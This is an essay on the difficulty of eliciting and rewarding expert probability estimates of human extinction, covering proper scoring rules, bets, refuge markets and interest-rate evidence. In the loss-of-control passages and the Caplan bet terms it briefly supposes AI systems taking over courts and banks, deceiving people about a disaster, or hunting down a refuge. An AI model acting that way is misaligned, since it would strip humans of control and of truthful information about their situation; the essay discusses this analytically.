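# Paying experts for probability estimates of human extinction: what incentive schemes can and cannot do

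## Why can an estimate of the probability of extinction not be scored like other forecasts?

Expert elicitation is the practice of asking specialists for a numerical estimate of how likely they think an event is. Researchers use it when there are too few past cases to calculate a probability from, and human extinction is the extreme case because it has never happened. Even so, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 quantified claims about existential hazards, meaning threats that could end humanity or destroy its civilisation. The claims covered 13 kinds of hazard and came from methods as different as analysing geological data and polling opinion.

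In a forecasting tournament, specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) put the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Nobody can tell an expert who gives that estimate whether it is a good one. A weather forecaster who announces a 3% chance of rain knows by nightfall whether it rained, and after a thousand such forecasts she can check whether it rained on about thirty of those days. Contests pay other forecasters by results, but an organiser cannot pay the AI expert that way because she has neither a single result nor a series of them.

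### What a stated probability means

On the frequentist account, a probability rests on how often an event has occurred in past observations, and human extinction has no such frequency. Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan, who remarked that nobody can verify apocalyptic predictions by experiment, "at least not more than once". Models built from smaller events are of limited help because their inputs still depend on judgement. Two groups estimated the chance that laboratory research on modified influenza viruses would set off a pandemic, using the same simple model that multiplies the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability of a biosecurity failure. Beard and colleagues note that the two groups' answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

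The expert's 3% is therefore a subjective probability, which is how strongly she believes that the event will happen. It is not arbitrary, because she should give reasons that other people can contest, and Bayes' theorem determines how far each new piece of evidence should change it. But she has to start from a prior, the probability she assigned before considering the evidence. In most sciences, the data soon outweigh a poor prior. Evidence about existential risk is too sparse for that, so her final estimate depends heavily on her prior.

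Economists define this kind of belief by the choices a person would make. In his lecture notes *ExpEcon Methods* (last updated March 2026), Healy says a person has belief p in an event if she is indifferent between winning a prize if the event occurs and winning the same prize with a known probability p. For example, if she is indifferent between receiving $8 if it rains tomorrow and holding a lottery ticket with a 30% chance of winning $8, she believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 30%. Elicitation means getting her to state that number.

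An organiser can ask experts for an estimate and pay them nothing or a flat fee. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment schemes, explains that this may not be enough. Working out what one believes about a hard question takes effort, and respondents who earn the same whatever they write have no material reason to make that effort. Lehmann's model also assumes that respondents do not care what the organiser does with their answers. He concedes that political advisers do care and require different schemes. Many experts on extinction presumably care too.

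### How a proper scoring rule pays for honesty

A forecasting question resolves when someone establishes its true answer. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the resolved answer into a reward. Here p is the probability the expert believes, q is the probability she reports, and x is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The rule is proper if reporting q = p maximizes her expected reward, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower expected reward.

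The oldest such rule goes back to a 1950 paper by Brier. Written as a reward, it pays 1 − (x − q)². Since the expert thinks the event will happen with probability p, the reward she expects is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²]

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term contains her report. It is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so her expected reward is highest when she reports what she believes. Any other report lowers it by the square of the gap between her report and her belief. If she believes 30% and reports 50%, she loses 0.04 on average, out of a maximum reward of 1.

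This works because of the squaring. If the organiser instead paid q when the event happened and 1 − q when it did not, the expert's expected reward would change linearly with q, with slope 2p − 1. For any belief under 50%, the slope is negative and her best report is zero, so the AI expert who believes 3% would report 0%. Healy uses this linear rule as his example of an improper one.

Many other formulas are proper. Healy describes the general method for constructing them, which he credits to Savage and Schervish. It starts with a convex curve over all beliefs from 0 to 1. The payments for a report q come from the straight line that touches the curve at q. The line's height at 1 is the payment if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the payment if it does not. The Brier reward comes from the curve 1 − p(1 − p).

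The main alternative to the Brier reward is the logarithmic score, which pays ln(q) if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of how statisticians draw beliefs out of experts, uses this rule to illustrate scoring. The expected score, p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), peaks where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which again means q = p. The logarithmic score punishes confident mistakes more severely. An expert who wrongly calls an event impossible gets a Brier reward of zero and can recover on later questions, but her logarithmic score is minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic scoring for tournaments on existential risk partly for that reason. On the question of extinction itself, though, an expert would incur the infinite penalty only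 if humanity died out, and then nobody could record it.

Both proofs assume that the expert is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average payoff. A risk-averse expert may misstate her estimate to make her income steadier. Healy lists several remedies, including very small stakes and payment in chances to win a fixed prize.

Another condition, which matters more for extinction, is that the chance of a forecast being scored must not depend on the outcome. Lehmann points out that experts still do best by reporting honestly even if the organiser will probably never learn the truth, because a small chance of scoring multiplies every term in the expected reward by the same factor. Experts who predict which of ten studies will replicate, for example, have reason to be honest as long as somebody might repeat one of them. Extinction fails this condition because an expert might well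 be paid if humanity survives but certainly will not be if it dies out.

When someone can check the outcome, a risk-neutral expert scored against it does best by being honest, whatever other forecasters report. Lehmann considers this sufficient reason to score against the truth whenever it is available. But this guarantees only honesty, because an expert with a foolish belief expects to earn the most by reporting it. Experts' accuracy can be compared only after many questions have resolved and their scores have accumulated. A question that cannot be resolved provides neither an incentive to be honest nor a record of accuracy.

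Some scholars would deliberately give up proper scoring rules for extinction forecasts because they consider underestimating such a risk a far worse mistake than overestimating it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would instead have forecasters report unbiased estimates and let policy-makers decide how much weight to give a small chance of an enormous loss. They argue that if officials ignore every risk below 1%, researchers should educate the officials rather than inflate the forecasts, because the field would lose its credibility if it inflated them. This division of labour is persuasive, but it assumes that someone can apply a proper rule.

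### Four obstacles

Lehmann sorts reports that an organiser cannot check immediately into four groups, according to who can observe the truth and when. The first includes forecasts of next quarter's sales, which the organiser can score with a proper scoring rule when the figure arrives in a few months. The second includes an eyewitness's account of a crime that the police officer did not see and nobody can see again. The third includes a drug-trial patient's reports of side effects that only she can ever observe. Lehmann also puts long-term forecasts in this group, because we may all be dead before the answer arrives. The fourth covers reports about events that would make the reward meaningless, such as a firm's bankruptcy or a global catastrophe.

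Lehmann's bankruptcy example isolates the problem of worthless payment. A manager wants to know how likely the firm is to fail next quarter and promises to pay an adviser for accuracy once the quarter is over. Everyone will know the outcome within months, but a bankrupt firm pays nobody. The adviser therefore gains from accuracy only if the firm survives, so she does best to report a probability of zero whatever she believes. In Lehmann's other example, a policy-maker asks experts how likely a pandemic is to cause a major catastrophe. The policy-maker might still be able to pay afterward, but the experts will make little effort for a reward that reaches them after the catastrophe.

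In the extreme case of extinction, neither the payment nor Healy's test for a belief works. Given a choice between $8 if humanity dies out by 2100 and a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of $8, the AI expert would take the ticket. She would take it even if the chance were far smaller, because she can't spend money after humanity is extinct. Her choices would therefore be the same as those of someone who thinks extinction is impossible.

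A forecast that a firm will fail can be scored because creditors and courts remain to confirm the failure, but extinction would leave nobody to confirm it. This obstacle would remain even if a contract solved the problem of payment. The question can only ever be resolved as "no", by people alive in 2100. Suppose they compute Brier rewards for the old forecasts. An expert who said 3% gets 0.9991. A colleague who said 0.4%, roughly the answer of the tournament's superforecasters (people picked for their excellent records on short-run questions), gets 0.99998. The lower estimate gets the higher reward whenever anyone can do this calculation, however great the danger really was.

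Survival would be only weak evidence of which of the two had judged better. One put its probability at 97% and the other at 99.6%, so observing it would favour the lower estimate of extinction risk by a factor of only 1.03. *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the participants understood that survival in a single timeline would hardly settle the matter.

The lack of surviving observers also biases the evidence from the past. If an event had wiped out our ancestors, we would not be here to record it, so our history contains no such event even if such events were once very probable. This gap is known as the "anthropic shadow", and Beard and colleagues observe that most estimates of existential risk ignore it. An organiser who checked experts' estimates against the historical frequency of disasters would therefore be using a record that necessarily omits the relevant cases.

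Delay is a more ordinary obstacle. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Someone will presumably be alive to count the deaths, and money will presumably still have value, but the forecasters will be dead. An expert who is 40 in 2026 would be 114 in 2100, so a payment due then gives her little reason to work hard now, unless she cares a great deal about her heirs or her reputation. She also can't learn from her mistakes, because she never sees the outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock cite earlier work suggesting that forecasters who get late feedback make bolder forecasts and rely more heavily on their favourite theories, so delay may reduce accuracy as well as effort.

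Extinction would prevent scoring even without a long delay. A question about extinction by 2030 resolves within the working life of most experts, but if the answer were "yes", nobody would be left to observe it or benefit from being paid.

In all of these cases, what happened is not open to dispute, even if the outcome comes too late or no one observes it. A scoring rule also needs a judge who can say what happened and is free to say it. Lehmann's classification has no group for disputed outcomes because it assumes that someone could in principle observe the truth. That assumption is in doubt for some of the outcomes that worry AI researchers most.

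### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

Extinction in the strict sense means that no human beings remain, but question writers often use a looser definition. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses a tournament on existential risk that counted a fall of the world population below 5,000 as extinction. Under that definition, a few thousand people might be alive when the question resolves as "yes", but they probably would not pay out on forecasts.

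Existential catastrophe is a wider term than extinction. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the proposal that it means the extinction of the human species. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the subject, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for a desirable future. This covers a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and some kinds of lasting dystopia. An expert can therefore give 3% for extinction and a much higher figure for existential catastrophe without contradiction, so anyone who compares published numbers needs to know which question the expert was answering.

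Unlike extinction, a global catastrophe leaves survivors who could count the dead and, if institutions held, score the forecasts. The term has no single crisp definition, according to the same review. The tournament's organisers defined it as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and at that threshold most people would survive. Money might keep part of its value, so forecasters would have less incentive to under-report than with extinction, though they would still have some. Attributing the deaths to a single cause is likely to be contentious. Beard and colleagues observe that global catastrophes tend to combine a triggering event, a systemic collapse that spreads the damage and a failure to take precautions. If a faulty AI system contributed to a nuclear war, one judge could attribute the deaths to AI and another to nuclear weapons.

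Judging whether a forecast event has happened is most seriously a problem for loss of control over AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the report's 2025 edition, which spoke of "no clear path to regaining control". If engineers could see how to regain control but only at ruinous expense, the case would meet the 2026 definition but arguably not the 2025 one. The same paper quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A failure lasting a few hours in a single model could fit that description.

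*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared definitions of this sort and found them too diverse to yield a common one. Some are based on control and others on oversight. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that writers on the subject often fail to define control at all. It also argues that humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. A judge who looked only for an AI system in control would miss such a case.

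The timing is also unclear. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, whereas earlier work on AI safety treated it as a threshold that a sufficiently capable system either crosses or does not. The paper argues that loss of control can build up through drift and growing dependence, and notes that a chatbot slipping past a guardrail is technically an instance. On this view, there may be no day on which a judge could declare that the event had occurred. A question writer can set an arbitrary threshold, but then the experts are forecasting how the judge will apply it.

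A forecast that humanity will permanently lose control of AI is also hard to score, because nobody can observe that the loss is permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it is impossible, and notes that the impossible cases need not end in extinction or catastrophe. People might survive in a world they no longer direct. They could observe a recovery if one came, but until then a judge could report only that nobody had regained control so far.

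The judge might also no longer be free to rule truthfully. If AI systems controlled the forecasting platform, the courts and the banks, the judge would still rule that humans were in charge. The ruling would be the same if humans really were in charge, so it wouldn't show whether they were. An expert who foresaw this would expect that ruling in either case, and a proper scoring rule would reward her for predicting it, even if it was false.

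The table sets the obstacles against the outcomes, for questions with a deadline of 2100.

| Obstacle | Extinction | Catastrophe with survivors | Permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No observer | Applies in full to strict extinction | Absent | Absent while people survive |
| Delay beyond the experts' lifetimes | Applies | Applies | Applies, and no date can confirm permanence |
| Worthless payment | Applies in full | Applies in part, more so as severity grows | Depends on what people can still own and spend |
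| Disputed outcome or unfree judge | Mostly limited to the cause | Cause and death toll open to dispute | Applies in full |

An earlier deadline, such as 2030, removes most of the delay and leaves the other obstacles where they were.

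## Can an expert be paid if the event would make the payment worthless?

The adviser in Lehmann's bankruptcy example does best to report no risk at all, because she collects only if the firm survives. An expert on extinction is in the same position, and no payment formula helps if the money arrives after the deadline. The organiser can instead pay part of the money in advance. The expert's answer then depends on her belief about the risk, but also on how she values money now against money later. This is a minor complication if the risk is one in two, but it can distort her answer by more than the risk itself if the risk is one in a hundred.

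Except where a named author supplies them, the calculations below follow from the definitions already given and have no published source.

### If the money arrives only on survival

Let f(q) be the reward for a report of q if humanity survives to the deadline. If humanity dies out, the expert gets nothing that she can use. An expert who believes p therefore expects

(1 − p) · f(q)

Her belief scales the expected reward for every report by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which report earns the most. An expert who puts extinction at 1% and a colleague who puts it at 90% will both report the q that maximizes f(q). Under the Brier reward, f(q) is 1 − q², which is largest at q = 0, so both will report 0.

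Other formulas have the same problem. Any strictly proper rule must make its largest survival payment for a report of 0, since otherwise someone certain of survival would have reason to report another number. If the organiser instead uses an improper rule that pays most on survival for a report of 5%, all the experts will report 5%. A menu of contracts also fails, because if every contract pays only on survival, every expert will pick the one that pays most. Risk aversion doesn't help, since even a cautious expert prefers the larger payment in the only outcome where she can spend it.

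The temptation to report zero is small, though. An expert who believes the probability is 3% and says so gives up only 90 cents of a $1,000 Brier reward if humanity survives. Many experts would forgo that much to answer honestly. But they would then be acting out of conscience or professional pride, which the organiser could have relied on without offering a reward.

### If money keeps part of its value

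A catastrophe that leaves survivors may leave them with money that still buys something. Suppose that a dollar after the event is worth a fraction w of a dollar without it, and let g(q) be the reward if the event happens. The expert now expects

p · w · g(q) + (1 − p) · f(q)

Apart from a constant factor, this is what she would expect from ordinary scoring if her belief were pw/(pw + 1 − p). Any strictly proper rule therefore leads her to report

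q = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

The expert reports her true odds multiplied by w. If she believes the probability is 10% and thinks money would lose nine-tenths of its value (w = 0.1), she reports about 1.1%. As w approaches zero, so does her report, which matches the survival-only result.

An organiser who knew w could reverse the distortion or promise ten times as much money after the catastrophe to make up for the lost value. But w depends on which banks and shops would still be open, and each expert has her own view of that. The table shows what an expert who reports 1.1% actually believes, for different values of w.

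| Value of a dollar after the event (w) | Belief behind a report of 1.1% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 53% |

The first row is included because w can exceed 1. If a pandemic impoverishes an expert but the shops stay open, she may value an extra $100 more than she did before. If she expects this, she overstates the risk. With w = 2, she reports 18% when she believes the probability is 10%. So for catastrophes with survivors, an organiser can't be sure whether payment pushes estimates down or up.

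Statisticians have studied this problem for less extreme events. A wheat farmer who forecasts a drought already stands to lose money in one, so a reward means more to her in a dry year. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999), which goes back to work by Kadane and Robert Winkler, examines three ways of eliciting a probability: lotteries, scoring rules, and promissory notes that pay if the event occurs. All three work if the expert values every extra dollar equally. If she doesn't, but has no other stake in the event, lotteries still work, and scoring rules and promissory notes work if the payments are very small. If she also has a stake in the event, all three can give the wrong probability.

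Everyone has a stake in extinction, so Healy's remedies for risk aversion (tiny payments and chances to win a fixed prize) can't make the method work here. They don't change the difference in value between a dollar before the event and a dollar after it.

Better instruments would not solve the problem either. An expert who believes 10% and has w = 0.1 makes the same choice in every bet on the event as one who believes 1.1% and has w = 1, so an observer could not tell them apart from their actual choices. Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, credits Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983) with showing that an observer can recover a person's probabilities if the observer also knows what that person would choose under a hypothetical set of probabilities.

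For example, the organiser asks the expert to imagine that the chance of a catastrophe is exactly 50%. If she would then be indifferent between receiving $100 only if the catastrophe happens and $10 only if it doesn't, her w is 0.1, and a paid report of 1.1% corresponds to a belief of 10%. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *State-dependent utilities*, prove a related theorem using imaginary choices in which a separate experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world. Their theorem doesn't require any prize to have the same value in every state. This suits catastrophes, since it is hard to think of a prize that would be worth the same whether or not one happened.

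The method's weakness is that the organiser must trust the experts' hypothetical answers. He can't run an experiment that decides whether a pandemic breaks out, so an expert loses no money by answering carelessly, and one who wants her estimate to look alarming can claim that her w is tiny. For strict extinction, the method has nothing to correct because every paid report is 0.

### Extinction questions on markets and forecasting sites

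In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. A contract that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by 2100 is useless to every trader, however likely she thinks extinction is. The opposite contract pays $1 if humanity survives. Suppose a trader would otherwise leave her money in the bank until 2100. She could use either the savings or the payout only if humanity survived, so her decision to buy depends on the interest she would lose, not on how likely she thinks extinction is.

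The lost interest can be large. At 2% a year after inflation, 23 cents invested in 2026 grows to a dollar by 2100. If the market pays no interest on stakes, an informed trader will buy the survival contract only when it costs less than 23 cents, which means the extinction contract costs more than 77 cents. If enthusiasts bid the extinction contract up to 10 or 40 cents, she has no financial reason to correct them. The price could stay at almost any level below 77 cents, and an observer could not infer from it what informed traders believe.

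Forecasting platforms that award points or rankings face the same difficulty, because a high rank would be as worthless as money after extinction. A user who cared only about her rank in 2100 would enter the lowest number the platform accepts. If users enter 1% or 5% anyway, something other than the score motivates them, and their figures are best read as the answers of people who were asked without being paid.

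Some question writers make human survival a condition in the rules. In *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, a question on the prediction site Manifold, users bet on whether the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky would then admit that he was wrong about AI and doom. The question resolves as "N/A" if every human dies within 24 months of the economy becoming mostly automated. The price can therefore be a reasonable estimate of the chance that he would admit it if people survive, but it gives no information about whether they will survive.

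*Bets on an Extreme Future* notes that both the bettors and the currency may be gone after the event, and proposes betting now on how people will bet when they are closer to it. The earlier bettors can then be paid before the event. But if the later bettors can be paid only if they survive, the earlier ones are predicting a price that is already distorted.

### Paying the pessimist first

An expert's belief affects how much she values a payment due only if humanity survives, compared with money today. Someone who expects to die with everyone else in 2029 should be willing to sell a dollar due in 2030 for very little now. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias suggested that people who want to bet against the end of the world could lend someone money, to be repaid with interest after the supposed date.

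The economist Caplan (2017), who considers the fear of AI-driven extinction fanciful, made such a bet with Yudkowsky. He sent Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human aims ends the world before 2030.

Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the detailed terms, most of which deal with disputes. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth, or if a person who controls an AI deliberately uses it to end the world. If everyone seems to be alive and nobody definitely knows of a disaster caused by AI, the two men will treat the world as intact, even though an AI might be deceiving them. They thus agree in advance to accept the ruling of a judge who may not be free. The drawback is that a permanent loss of control counts as survival if people are still alive.

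Yudkowsky received $100 in 2017 and must repay $200 in 2030 if humanity survives, so whether he gains from the bet depends on his probability of extinction by 2030 and on how he values money over time. If he values dollars now and later equally, that probability must exceed 50%. If he could earn 2% a year after inflation, the threshold falls to about 35%. At 5.5% it falls to zero, because even someone certain of survival could invest the $100, double it by 2030 and break even. Caplan noticed this and described the wager as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

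Yudkowsky also had a motive unrelated to the odds. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and the terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this record to keep the world from being destroyed. If the announcement is taken literally, Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet is poor evidence of how likely he thought extinction was.

Nine years later, *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reported a similar wager between Caplan and Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is intact at the start of 2030. The loan doubles in less than four years, an interest rate of at least 19% a year. Because the loan is short, the threshold is less sensitive to ordinary interest rates. At 2% a year, Colbourn needs to believe that doom is at least 46% likely. A pessimist who could borrow from a bank at 10% would do better to take that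 loan instead. One who accepts 19% may be unable to get a bank loan, or may value the publicity a bet brings to the danger.

AI pessimists can be sincere without borrowing heavily. Caplan remarks that he has never met one who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks sincere pessimists would. But someone who puts doom by 2030 at 30% still has a 70% chance of having to repay, and a debt large enough to change her life now could ruin her when it comes due. Lenders also protect themselves. A pessimist who must lock away $200 as security to borrow $100 has less to spend before the end than if she had never borrowed. Without security, the lender has to trust someone who doubts the world will last until the loan is due.

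### Prepaying a proper scoring rule

A single bet shows only whether a person's belief lies above or below a threshold. To get a number, the organiser can split a proper scoring rule into an advance and a later payment. The Brier reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. The organiser pays the amount for extinction today, while the expert can still spend it, and pays the difference if humanity survives:

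today: 1 − (1 − q)²

on survival: (1 − q²) − [1 − (1 − q)²] = 1 − 2q

On a scale of $1,000, an expert who reports 3% receives $59.10 today and another $940 on survival. One who reports 0.4% receives $7.98 today and $992 on survival. Reporting 3% instead of 0.4% therefore brings about $51 more now and $52 less on survival. An expert who values a dollar now and a dollar later equally will prefer the higher report only if she puts the chance of survival below about 98.3%. She faces the same kind of tradeoff between other possible reports, and she does best overall by reporting q = p.

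Few people value both kinds of dollar equally. Let v be what a dollar paid at the deadline is worth to the expert today, assuming that humanity survives. Her expected reward is

1 − (1 − q)² + (1 − p) · v · (1 − 2q)

and it is highest at

q = 1 − (1 − p)v

as long as that number lies between 0 and 1. Other strictly proper rules give the same result if the organiser splits them in this way, because the expert acts as though the chance of survival were (1 − p)v.

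With v = 0.99, a belief of 50% becomes a report of 50.5%, which hardly matters. But a belief of 1% becomes a report of about 2%, and a belief of zero becomes a report of 1%. The value of v can easily fall to 0.99, for example if the expert is slightly impatient, thinks there is a 1% chance that the organiser will default, or allows for dying of something else before the deadline. An expert who is certain of survival but discounts the future at 2% a year would report about 6% if asked in late 2026 about extinction by the start of 2030, and 77% if the deadline were 2100.

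The organiser can add interest to the survival payment to offset this, but any error in his estimate of v shifts the expert's report by almost the same amount. To distinguish the tournament's AI experts, who estimated 3%, from its superforecasters, who estimated 0.4%, he would need to know each person's v to within about one percentage point. If he adds too much interest and v rises to 1.02, an expert who believes the probability of extinction is 1% will report zero.

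He can't measure v separately either. The expert can use a dollar promised for 2030 only if humanity survives until then. If she would exchange it for 98 cents today, she may be perfectly patient and put the risk of extinction at 2%, or she may see no risk and be slightly impatient. He can learn only the product (1 − p)v from her choices.

Even so, prepayment is better than payment afterwards because it replaces w with v. Nobody knows how to estimate w, which may be close to zero. For short deadlines v is close to 1, and an organiser can estimate it roughly. If v is between 0.95 and 1, a belief of 50% produces a report between 50% and 52.5%. Prepaid scoring could therefore distinguish people who think doom by 2030 has a 50% chance from people who dismiss it.

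If an expert reports a probability above 50%, the payment on survival is negative, so the expert has to give money back, as Yudkowsky does if he loses. If the organiser can't enforce the debt, every expert does best to report 100%, take the full $1,000 and never return it, since an honest report can't earn more than that. The organiser can prevent this by refusing reports above 50%, but then they can't tell a belief of 60% from one of 90%.

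### Places in a refuge

In Overcoming Bias' *Refuge Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes shelter tickets as an asset that traders could hold today and that would stay valuable until just before extinction. The shelter might be in a mine, with food and power for years. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers would live there with ten technicians and thirty amateurs, and the doors would open every six months for supplies and new residents. Each ticket would entitle its holder to one of the amateur places for a given period.

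A trader who holds a ticket to a shelter can profit before any disaster happens. If warning signs appear, more people want shelter, the ticket price rises, and she can sell while money still has value. Nobody has to establish afterwards whether humanity survived. Unlike a cash payment, a ticket also gains value in the outcomes where money loses it.

The price of a ticket would also reflect interest rates, general wealth and the state of the local economy. To correct for these, Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* pairs each refuge with a resort that is equally spartan but offers little protection. The number of resort tickets a trader must give up for one refuge ticket then indicates the danger. Hanson puts the cost of a shelter for 36 people over four years at $2 million, or less than $14,000 per person per year.

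He would also sell conditional tickets, valid only if, for example, a government has begun a geo-engineering programme by a certain date. If a refuge ticket trades for fewer resort tickets with the programme than without it, traders expect the programme to reduce the danger.

Hanson acknowledges that ticket holders might not reach the refuge in time, so he suggests selling each place several times over at different levels of priority. He also acknowledges that the managers might turn holders away, but argues that prices would stay informative as long as holders had a substantial chance of admission, and would mislead policy-makers only if a policy changed that chance. He has no good correction for changes in the number of places. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that whoever held power in a crisis would confiscate the tickets. Another argued that the price would reflect the end of the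 world "plus a lot of other stuff", and that traders lack the full set of assets needed to separate the two.

A small calculation supports the second reader. Suppose a buyer values surviving in a refuge at $2 million. If she thinks the chance of disaster during the ticket's period is 1 in 10,000, and that the refuge would raise her chance of survival by 50 percentage points, she will pay $100 more than for the resort. She will pay the same $100 more if she thinks the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 and the refuge would help by only 5 points. An observer can't tell from the price which she believes. This is less of a problem for conditional tickets, because comparing two policies at the same refuge cancels most of the unknowns, provided that the policies don't change the kind of disaster people fear.

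The scheme does not work for strict extinction. A disaster that kills everyone also kills the people in the refuge, so fear of it adds nothing to the ticket price. Ticket prices might reflect the danger of a pandemic or a nuclear winter, but hardly that of a hostile AI system able to find and open the refuge.

### Interest rates as evidence

The product (1 − p)v also applies to ordinary lending. A lender can enjoy repayment in thirty years only if humanity survives, so lenders who feared extinction would demand more interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, conclude that economists can look for beliefs about AI in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

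Their reasoning starts from why people save. Someone who expects AI to make her rich has less need to save, and someone who expects AI to kill her has no use for savings. Either way she saves less, and with fewer savings on offer borrowers must pay more. The simplest textbook version, the Ramsey rule, is

r ≈ ρ + h + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, h is the annual chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer. Each percentage point of annual extinction risk adds about one point to the interest rate. Caplan's first bet fits the same pattern: an annual risk of slightly over 5% makes survival for thirteen years an even chance, which matches a loan that doubles in that time.

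Chow and colleagues consider a hopeful scenario, economic growth above 30% a year, and a bad one, extinction. They show that both raise interest rates in several families of economic model. Their new evidence concerns growth. In data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, and surveys of inflation forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. For extinction, they can only draw on research into how individuals save when they expect to die sooner, because no market has ever priced a known threat to everyone.

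In the essay that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong. Halperin largely held to this view in an interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (31 March 2026). He put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He attributed the rise since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy, and thought heavy borrowing by AI companies was probably contributing. In his view, interest rates can rule out a general expectation of growth above 10% or 30% in the near future, but they can't distinguish 5% growth from the present 2% or 3%.

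The same limit applies to extinction. A 3% risk spread evenly from now to 2100 would add only 0.04 percentage points to the interest rate. Detecting that would require knowing what the rate would be without AI far more precisely than anyone does. An error of one percentage point in that baseline is equivalent to a 26% chance of extinction over thirty years. Low rates are therefore some evidence against a widespread belief in imminent extinction, but they can't show whether people estimate the risk at 0.4%, 3% or even 10%.

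Economists also dispute whether AI would raise interest rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a Marginal Revolution blog post, objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If growth mainly brings new goods, such as treatments that prolong life, people might save more to afford them. This objection applies only to the part of the argument that assumes AI brings growth.

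Caleb Maresca (2025) found in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* that AI could push interest rates up before it arrives, because households would compete for the wealth that determines their share of automated labour. A year later he reached the opposite result with a different model, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. If optimism about AI can lower rates, it could offset the upward effect of fear, and the level of interest rates might not show that investors took extinction seriously.

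Changes in interest rates when news about AI arrives might be more revealing. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined yields on US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was statistically significant only around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier.

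This is odd on the simple theory, because faster progress should raise either hopes of growth or fears of extinction, and both should push yields up. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, in a basic model, the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome (anything that makes money irrelevant, whether extinction or unlimited plenty) by 0.098 points. If the declines in probability lasted and added up over 30 releases, the annual probability would have fallen by almost three points. Investors would then have had to start from a probability of at least 3% a year, which is hard to believe.

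To isolate this channel, Andrews and Farboodi compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity. Both kinds would be worthless after extinction, so its probability cancels out of the ratio of their prices. At longer maturities, the ratio changed around the time of the releases, so a change in the probability of extinction or unlimited plenty can be at most part of the explanation.

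Andrews and Farboodi list several other explanations for falling yields. AI might shift wealth towards people who own shares and leave the buyers of safe bonds worse off, as in Maresca's later model. It might enrich households that save a lot. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that falling yields reflect pessimism about growth. As Andrews and Farboodi describe it, their explanation is that good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

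*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to an earlier version of their paper, compared releases of open models, which anyone can download, with releases of closed models, which companies keep to themselves. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it found that yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones. Yields would rise if investors considered open models more dangerous, but also if they expected those models to spread prosperity faster.

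## How well can very small probabilities be elicited and rewarded at all?

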